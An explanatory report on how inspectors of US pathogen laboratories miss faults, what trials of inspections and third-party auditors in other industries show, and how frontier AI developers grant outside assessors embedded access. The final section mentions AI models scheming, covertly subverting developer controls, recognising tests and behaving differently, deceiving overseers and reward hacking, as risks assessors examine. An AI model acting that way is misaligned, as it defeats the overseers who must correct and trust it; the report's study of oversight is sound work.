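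Comparing two examinations of the same site avoids part of this problem. At both Texas A&M and Dugway, investigators who arrived after the alarm was raised found serious faults that routine inspectors had not acted on, including unapproved access, contamination and manipulated records. Some of these faults may have arisen after the last routine visit, and two badly run sites cannot represent more than 200 registered entities. But the investigators tested surfaces, watched recorded video, read medical files and compared staff lists with actual access, all of which any inspector can do.

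## What government reviews found wrong with the inspectors

Routine inspectors missed serious faults at Texas A&M and Dugway that later investigators found with ordinary methods. Several government reviews help explain why. They examined who employed the inspectors, how they spent their time, how well they were trained and what happened to their findings. GAO published the fullest review in October 2017, after convening 18 experts and interviewing staff at 18 registered entities.

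GAO judged the program by five criteria it had used in earlier reviews of nuclear safety and of oil and gas management, where accidents are rare but can be very serious.

| Criterion | What it requires | What GAO found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Overseers are separate from those they oversee | Both halves of the program sat in agencies that owned registered laboratories |
| Ability to perform reviews | Access, and the knowledge to check compliance | Full access, but no formal assessment of which work was riskiest |
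| Technical expertise | Enough qualified staff | Well-qualified inspectors, but gaps in staffing and training |
| Transparency | Key information reaches those most affected | A public annual report since 2016, but few shared lessons from accidents |
| Enforcement authority | Clear and sufficient power to compel compliance | A range of powers, used inconsistently |

GAO identified weaknesses that could lead inspectors to miss more faults, but did not estimate how many they missed. The two departments that run the program agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them all as implemented. Its closing notes describe new procedures, risk scores and training courses, but give no figures on whether inspectors now catch more faults.

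### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

The CDC owns registered laboratories, and so does the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs the Department of Agriculture's half of the program. They agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 that the CDC would lead inspections of the Department of Agriculture's. But GAO found that APHIS led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories between May and December 2015. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the new rule.

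The exchange does not fully separate the agencies, even when they follow it. CDC inspectors still took part in inspections of CDC laboratories because they knew more about human diseases. Some APHIS inspectors said they sometimes lacked the knowledge for part of an inspection and relied on CDC colleagues for it. Program officials saw advantages in keeping the program inside the two agencies, because inspectors could consult government scientists about unfamiliar equipment and the program could respond quickly to emergencies such as the Dugway shipments.

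In December 2017 the program adopted a written procedure for deciding which agency leads an inspection, and it now checks compliance before and after each one. The procedure requires the CDC to lead at laboratories that APHIS owns, but not at other Department of Agriculture laboratories. At least one of the three inspections GAO objected to would therefore be allowed today, because it was at a laboratory of the department's Agricultural Research Service. An outside review finished in March 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the program had changed reporting lines at APHIS and planned regular assessments by an independent board, according to GAO, but it remained inside the CDC and APHIS.

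The conflict of interest probably explains little about why inspectors miss faults. CDC inspectors missed serious faults at Texas A&M's laboratories and at Dugway, neither of which the CDC owned. A conflict seems more likely to affect what the program does after it learns of a problem. In 2016 GAO found that the program had referred various laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill a pathogen completely, but had not referred two such incidents in 2014 at laboratories of the CDC's parent department. That looks like favouritism, though two cases can't establish it, and the program had no consistent written criteria for referrals at the time. It adopted criteria in September 2017 and added detailed enforcement procedures the following spring.

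### Counting vials

Many of the experts and laboratory staff whom GAO consulted thought inspectors spent too much time on inventories. Inspectors counted vials, compared them with the records and checked that names matched, down to whether "Rob" in one document was "Robert" in another. The experts said this did little to prevent theft, because a thief could take a trace of material from a vial without changing the count and grow more elsewhere.

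Program officials noted that laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003. But if a thief can steal a pathogen without changing the inventory count, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no thefts took place. Inventory checks can still expose poor control of pathogens, as they did at Fort Detrick in 2008, so the case against them is that inspectors spend too much time on them.

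The program emphasizes security partly because Congress created it in response to terrorism. APHIS officials told GAO that moving too far from security could undermine that purpose. They also said security is much easier to inspect. An inspector can see whether a door has a lock, but it is harder to judge whether staff carry out a dangerous procedure safely. Some of GAO's experts thought that too little attention to whether procedures worked had contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. The program replied that validating procedures was the laboratories' job. New rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods of killing pathogens, but left the validation to them.

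GAO recommended that the program identify the riskiest laboratory activities and focus its inspections on them. By September 2020 the program was using two scores to decide which entities to inspect. One reflects an entity's size and its select agents, among other things. The other, a compliance score, reflects past suspensions, severe observations and corrective action plans. Both scores rank entities, so inspectors can use them to choose a site but not to decide which work to examine there. The compliance score also depends on what earlier inspectors noticed. Before 2015, Dugway's faulty method of killing anthrax would not have affected it, because no inspector had recorded the fault.

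The HHS inspector general had suggested another factor, whether an entity has previously reported losses or releases. That would use more of the available evidence, but laboratories that report incidents honestly would then get more inspections than those that don't report them.

Inspectors can also apply a rule correctly and still approve a weak site because the rule requires too little. In 2008 GAO checked the outer security of the country's five working level 4 laboratories against a list of 15 controls, such as barriers, armed patrols and metal detectors. Three laboratories had 15, 14 and 13 controls. The CDC had also approved the other two, which had 4 and 3, and one of them had a window that looked directly into a room where staff handled level 4 agents.

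The select agent rules did not require any specific perimeter controls, so an inspector could not have cited a laboratory for lacking one. The three stronger sites had to meet extra requirements from the federal agencies that owned or controlled them. GAO chose the 15 controls itself and noted that having them all does not guarantee security. The controls would also do little to stop theft by staff. Still, the wide gap between approved sites shows how much the rules let each laboratory decide. In 2012 the government added physical security standards for the agents with the highest risk of misuse.

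### Staff, skill and consistency

In August 2017 the CDC's half of the program had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant. APHIS had 11 positions, up from seven in 2015. If all 11 APHIS positions were filled, the program had about one inspector for every five registered entities, and inspecting a large entity could take ten inspectors two weeks. APHIS inspectors generally spent 50% to 75% of their time travelling, while the CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40%. At one point APHIS assigned a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping.

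The workload delayed reports and approvals. The CDC took between 4 and 224 business days to send its inspection reports in 2016, and about 27% missed the 30-day target. Laboratories told GAO that approval of a major change, such as adding a room, could take a year or more, and one said it lost a grant while it waited. Such delays give laboratories a reason to avoid asking for approval, although GAO did not report that any had done so. The program later sent reports faster.

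Most laboratory representatives thought the inspectors had the necessary expertise. The vast majority of inspectors had advanced degrees, many of them doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. But inspectors seldom had time for conferences or outside courses, and they competed for training money with agency scientists who had research to present. CDC inspectors said they needed more training to keep up with new techniques. By September 2020 the program had set up 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones.

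The CDC had examined some of these problems itself. In summer 2015 its director, Tom Frieden, ordered a 90-day internal review. Its ten recommendations appear in CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*. Some entities told the reviewers that inspectors varied in skill and approach. Several laboratories later told GAO that some inspectors had presented their own idea of best practice as a legal requirement.

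The review recommended identifying the checklist items that inspectors could measure, and giving more specific instructions and training for those that needed judgement. These changes should make results fairer and easier to compare, but they could also make repeat inspections less useful. Inspectors who look at a site in different ways will miss different faults, so a second inspector may catch what the first missed. If every inspector follows the same detailed checklist, they can all miss a fault that the checklist omits.

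The CDC review also criticised the program's categories. The word "release" covered both a vial spilled inside a safety cabinet and anthrax spores drifting into a neighbourhood. At the time, the program counted a select agent as discovered only if a laboratory had grown it in culture. A patient's infection confirmed only by a molecular test did not require a discovery report, and the program's safety and security rules did not apply to the sample. The review asked for a severity scale, which was a step towards the low, moderate and serious grades that the program now uses.

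### Findings that stayed near the bottom

Inspection findings can also fail to reach anyone with the power to act on them. In 2016, GAO reviewed eight federal departments, and 15 agencies within them, that owned high-containment laboratories. Many conducted their own inspections in addition to the Select Agent Program's. Senior officials at five of the departments and eight of the agencies did not routinely receive inspection results. At four departments, they did not routinely receive accident reports either. The usual reason was that nobody was required to send them.

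A laboratory director who receives a critical report may fix the fault without telling anyone. Senior officials who see reports from many laboratories can notice faults that several share, and they control the budgets for repairs. In 2015 the four military laboratories that made dead anthrax each wrote their own method for killing it and shared little information, according to Federal News Network.

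Since a policy change in September 2020, Department of Agriculture laboratories must report critical inspection findings to senior department officials within two business days. The Department of Defense did the same for significant findings at its select agent laboratories, but not at its other laboratories, because it decided that their commander or director was the right person to receive the results. GAO closed its reporting recommendation to the Department of Defense as not implemented.

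### Fines for federal laboratories

The HHS inspector general can fine registered entities, both federal and private, and can fine individuals up to $250,000 per violation. In July 2015 Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the inspector general, told a House committee that the office had investigated 16 cases involving federal laboratories since 2002. Federal News Network reported that the office had fined none of these laboratories, though some were repeat offenders. Demske argued that fining a federal laboratory would only move money within the government, at a net cost to taxpayers, and might not improve compliance.

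GAO found that by the end of 2016, neither the inspector general nor APHIS's investigators had still ever fined a federal laboratory. The inspector general's office had by then adopted a policy of not fining them because it thought other measures, such as corrective action plans, worked better. But the Department of Agriculture said it would consider a fine if that seemed the best way to secure compliance. GAO's later notes on the program, through late 2020, describe new criteria for referring cases but no fine and no change in the inspector general's policy.

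The argument about moving public money is sound for the government as a whole but weaker for a single laboratory. A fine paid from the laboratory's own budget would penalize its managers even if taxpayers gained nothing. It could also leave less money for repairs and training, which supports the inspector general's preference for corrective action. The result is still uneven, since Texas A&M, a state university, paid a large fine while Dugway received only warning letters.

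Suspension affects a federal laboratory because it stops the work. Between 2003 and 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory. That one was presumably Dugway's, which was suspended in August 2015.

### Regulation by hazard in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators base their rules on the danger a microbe poses in the laboratory, not on a list of possible weapons. Canada's rules cover thousands of pathogens that need containment at the equivalent of level 2 or above, while the American list had 66 agents in 2017. A level 3 laboratory that studies only West Nile virus is outside the Select Agent Program, but similar laboratories in Britain and Canada are subject to inspection. Both countries have extra security rules for a smaller group of pathogens.

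In Britain the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, oversees laboratory safety, and police advisers handle security. The Executive began overseeing laboratories after a smallpox outbreak in 1978 and is separate from all the laboratories it inspects. It visits the equivalents of level 4 laboratories at least once a year. It lacks the staff to visit every level 3 laboratory, so it chooses among them by risk. Its inspectors examine a sample of a laboratory's safety measures and do not count vials on every visit. The Executive publishes its enforcement actions and prosecutions, but like the American program, it cannot fine or prosecute other government bodies.

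The Public Health Agency of Canada is less independent than its British counterpart, because it answers to the same minister as some of the laboratories it regulates. It generally licenses work for one year at the equivalent of level 4, three years at level 3 and five years at level 2. It aims to inspect level 3 and 4 laboratories at least once per licence, but may never visit a level 2 laboratory during its licence. Serious violations can bring up to ten years in prison. If people tell the agency about an accident, prosecutors cannot use what they said against them in a criminal case unless it was false or misleading. This protection is close to the non-punitive reporting that many American entities wanted.

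No published evidence shows that either country catches a larger share of unsafe practices. GAO described the two systems without comparing their results. British and Canadian officials said they had not found strict inventory rules effective at reducing safety risks, but they were judging their own methods. Canada's accident reports also can't show whether protection from prosecution encourages reporting, because the law took full effect in December 2015, the same month national reporting began.

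Britain and Canada inspect laboratories that the Select Agent Program never visits, which is the clearest advantage of their systems. But covering more laboratories leaves inspectors less time for each one, as Canada's five-year licences show. Licensing also did not prevent the 2007 leak at Pirbright, although a different British department regulated animal pathogens at the time.

### American reforms since May 2025

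In May 2025 a White House executive order on the safety of biological research suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or contagious. The order also gave officials 120 days to rewrite the policy on such research. In mid-July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether they had done so, according to Legis1 (2026).

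The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function. If research only might meet the definition, a single independent body must review it. Funding agencies had to establish that body by mid-October. The policy defines the research by its possible results instead of by a list of microbes, an approach similar to Britain's and Canada's. It leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

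Enforcement begins with the researchers, who must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy. When they state that it does not, the review body may audit up to 25% of those statements, but it could audit none. If it audited the full 25% and recognised 70% of the false statements it saw, it would catch about 18% of all false statements. The body also cannot learn from a proposal what staff later do in the laboratory. The policy relies on researchers to keep assessing their own work, and on a committee at each institution to check approved projects at least once a year. These internal checks are a weak safeguard on their own, because self-inspections at select agent laboratories found far fewer faults than government inspectors did.

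The penalties are stronger. An institution that commits a violation can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Awards must also state that compliance is material to payment, which is the test in the False Claims Act. That law lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Staff often know of a fault before any inspector does, so these lawsuits may prove more useful than the audits.

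The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would impede research on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, had already criticised the executive order and related bills for focusing on federally funded proposals when risks change throughout a project. The final policy partly addresses this by requiring checks during the work, but its funding ban does not cover privately funded research.

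The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes a broader change. The draft policy would extend the agency's genetic engineering guidelines to all biohazards and strengthen the biosafety committees at research institutions. Comments closed on October 19. The policy would cover many microbes that are not select agents, but only as a funding agency's policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that the Select Agent Program is the only federal biosafety regime with enforceable legal penalties, and that federal policies generally do not cover privately funded work.

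An independent agency remains a proposal. Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) called for one separate from every body that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. A national commission on biotechnology and NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also support a new agency. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would require the White House to look for gaps in oversight and plan how to consolidate it. FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* suggests this could lead to an agency, though the bill itself would not create one. A separate bill from Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters would create a Life Sciences Research Security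 Board focused on gain-of-function research, according to Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*.

With a separate agency, the CDC and APHIS would no longer regulate each other's laboratories, and the new agency could refer cases without having a sister office to protect. If Congress also gave it authority over all dangerous pathogens, that would close the largest gap in coverage. The agency would still need inspectors who can tell whether a procedure works, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the agencies and laboratories it would oversee.

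## Experiments on inspections and auditors in other industries

The proposals for more surprise visits and a separate agency assume that changing how inspectors work would make laboratories safer. The best test would be a controlled trial in which researchers randomly choose which laboratories get an inspection, or which kind they get, and compare what happens afterwards. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no such trial of real biosafety inspections.

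The closest study, *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory* (Qin, Tseng et al., 2023), showed 188 laboratory workers in Chengdu, China, pairs of hypothetical inspection schemes and asked under which they would be more willing to follow the safety rules. In the baseline scheme, the laboratory director inspects at a fixed time every week and takes no follow-up action. In the best-scoring scheme, a safety committee member inspects at a random time each month, each worker gets the results by email, and those who did badly are retrained. From the workers' choices, Qin and colleagues predicted that compliance would rise from 26% under the first scheme to 75% under the second. But they didn't observe anyone's work, and staff may not behave as they say they would.

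### Why laboratory records cannot show cause

Accident records from inspected workplaces are a poor guide to what the inspections achieved. The economist David Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Inspectors often visit because of a recent accident or complaint, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if inspections help. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes.

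This second effect can be large. Suppose 200 laboratories average one accident a year each, and differ only by chance. If inspectors visited every laboratory that had three or more accidents in a year, they would visit about 16, which would have averaged 3.3 accidents that year. The next year those laboratories would average one accident, a fall of 70%, even if the inspections did nothing.

Inspections can also change the records themselves. In the late 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, according to Levine. Likewise, a laboratory that reports more accidents after an inspection may be reporting them more honestly rather than having more of them.

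Registered entities also lack a comparison group, because inspectors visit nearly all of them. Selecting entities for inspection at random would create one. *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors* describes inspections in Lishui, China, where officials chose laboratories by random sampling. If the officials also tracked accidents at the laboratories they did not choose, they would have most of what a trial needs.

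### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At such low fees, some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second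 year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings more closely. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the repeat readings were. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible.

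The repeat readings show the total number of violations, which is needed to calculate a detection rate but is usually unknown. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually over the limit and auditors reported about 16% as over, so they disclosed at most 35% of the violations. If the true share of readings over the limit was the same at the reformed plants, the reform raised that maximum to about 88%.

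Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. The old system's main problem was therefore that auditors had little reason to report what they found, or to take readings at all.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extreme readings at unreformed plants also affected the average, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated drop.

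The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found readings above ten times the limit. It did so in under 10% of cases where they found readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave a plant slightly over the limit little new reason to improve.

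The trial tested the changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argued that the parts depend on one another, since auditors could take higher pay and still report inaccurately if nobody checked their work. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at all of those plants at the same time. The two-year trial may also have been too short for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding.

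Later evidence from China suggests that assigning monitors from outside may not be enough. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines firms that were assigned to run cities' air pollution stations without regard to the cities' characteristics. Some cities gave their assigned firm other contracts, and measured pollution dropped around the time of signing. The reform that introduced these assignments increased such contracts under officials still eligible for promotion, but not under those aged 58 or older. This pattern is consistent with cities buying favourable readings, so a ban on choosing one's own monitor may need to be paired with a ban on giving that monitor other business.

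Pathogen laboratories do not choose or pay their government inspectors, so the Gujarat result is weak evidence about those inspectors. It applies more to self-inspections and to AI developers that choose their own assessors.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. To test whether inspections reduce harm, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. They used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that inspectors check, which avoids the record-keeping problem.

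Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. That means the average injury cost about 18% less, so inspections may have prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five years. The study found no loss of jobs, sales or pay, and about 4% of inspected firms closed, compared with 6% of the others.

The regulator randomly selected firms to inspect, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from and so could not select a random comparison group. Instead, they matched each inspected firm to one of similar size in the same industry and region. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. The sample covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

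Later studies examined a federal OSHA program that targets workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises work by the same three researchers on a lottery that OSHA used to choose sites between 2001 and 2010. Their later paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), analyses the program further. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) reports a separate government-funded trial of inspections and warning letters. The U.S. Department of Labor's summary of it gives the trial's size.

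| Study | Workplaces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, California | 818 | 9.4% fewer injuries a year |
| Federal lottery, main planned analysis (Arnold Ventures) | 13,251 | 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, narrowly short of statistical significance |
| Federal program, later analysis (Johnson and colleagues) | Not stated in the abstract | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
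| Separate federal trial (Peto and colleagues) | 2,520 | No statistically significant effect |

The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces that the lottery chose, and it later inspected 24% of those the lottery didn't choose. The lottery therefore raised the chance of inspection by only about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives an effect of about 5% per inspected workplace, though this is rough because the later inspections had less time to take effect.

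The separate trial does not contradict these results, because it was too small to detect an effect of that size. If injuries varied as much as in the larger study, a reduction would have to be about 7% to be statistically significant in a trial of 2,520 workplaces. Peto and colleagues also cautioned that their result does not mean inspections had no benefit. On balance, the studies suggest that an inspection prevents some injuries, probably fewer than one in ten.

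None of these comparisons measures the effect of expecting an inspection, which may make uninspected workplaces safer too. That effect could matter more for pathogen laboratories, because every registered entity knows that inspectors will come.

Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The Select Agent Program also ranks entities by risk, but it has far fewer accidents to test its ranking against.

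### Whether polluters behave differently on monitored days

Many American air monitors measure particle pollution only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 monitoring sites. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often, so differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain any gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

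Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% in places where the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit, and almost zero where the air had been clean. Counties that break the limits face costly restrictions, so the gap was widest where counties had the most to gain from a low reading.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the gap. The gap was absent around sites that measured every day, and around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day schedule for pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running, and the gap disappeared. So polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days before the closure, and the monitor's readings had understated the usual level of pollution.

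Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. Cities were about 10% more likely to begin an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on those days. The difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. The satellite data don't show which polluters cut back, and the satellite measures each area only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning.

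More frequent checks seem to reduce the problem. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. According to an official estimate from 1993, a site cost $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured daily.

Whoever runs a pollution monitor can also switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

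In laboratories, Zou's result applies mainly to behavior that staff can change quickly. For example, some military laboratories cut back their select agent work during announced inspections.

### A trial of surprise visits to hospitals

In a Danish trial, inspectors found shortfalls at about the same rate whether or not they announced their hospital visits. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. All 23 expected inspectors on a set date, but inspectors visited the unannounced group about three months early. They checked each hospital against 113 indicators of quality and safety and recorded a shortfall in 4.0% of measurements on unannounced visits and 3.5% on announced ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

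The trial does not rule out a substantial effect. Its margin of error ranges from over a third fewer shortfalls on unannounced visits than on announced ones to about 70% more (2.5 percentage points).

The hospitals that knew the date also had little reason to prepare for it, because the results would not be published or affect their accreditation. Zou found gaming where a bad reading could have serious consequences, and a laboratory that can lose its registration is closer to that situation than these hospitals were. Australia has since made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals, after a 2017 trial, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

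### Why rare accidents are harder to study

Pollution and workplace injuries are frequent, and someone other than the inspected company can measure them. An engineer can take a second reading at the same chimney, and an injured worker has a reason to claim compensation. Accidents in pathogen laboratories are much rarer and often invisible, and the laboratory usually supplies the only record.

A trial like California's would be impractical for biosafety inspections because there are too few releases. Registered entities reported 83 in 2024. If the program inspected a random half of the entities and inspections cut releases by 9%, the inspected half would report about 38 releases a year and the other half about 42, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial would have to run for about 45 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would take even longer in practice,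 because a few entities account for many of the reports.

A trial would be much quicker if it counted faults instead of accidents. For example, it could assign surprise renewal inspections at random. But such a trial would not show whether finding more faults prevents accidents.

Regulators could also test the inspectors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In a laboratory, a supervisor could plant harmless faults, such as a vial of water not listed in the inventory, and count how many the inspectors find. This would directly measure how well inspectors recognize faults, but only those that are safe to plant.

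## How frontier AI developers are audited

Outside assessors examine American AI developers by invitation, on terms they negotiate with the company, whereas biosafety inspectors have a legal power to enter laboratories. Until autumn 2026, the assessors mostly tested models that a developer was about to release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, released in 2023. Outside groups tested whether GPT-5 would deceive its overseers and how well it could carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

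Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A scheming model could do harm inside the company long before release. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI developer to give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

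### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

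Anthropic chose METR but does not pay it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This removes the payment that gave Gujarat's pollution auditors a reason to please the plants they audited, but Anthropic still decides who audits it.

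METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the task and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

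METR publishes its own reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic decides whether a passage fits a category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

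Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

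Readers can therefore learn what METR concluded but can't check much of the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

If METR finds something bad, its main recourse is to publish it. A biosafety inspector's finding can lead to an order to stop work, but the announced terms give METR no such power.

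Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

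| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that its tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets priorities within the agreed access; a test of OpenAI's monitors is planned |
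| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

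Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its work is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member.

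Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, even if it found that one had deceived its overseers.

Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can delay a model's release, but Transluce can't compel it to act on a serious finding. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

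Under its terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes it hard to report a fault that left no record. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

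Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

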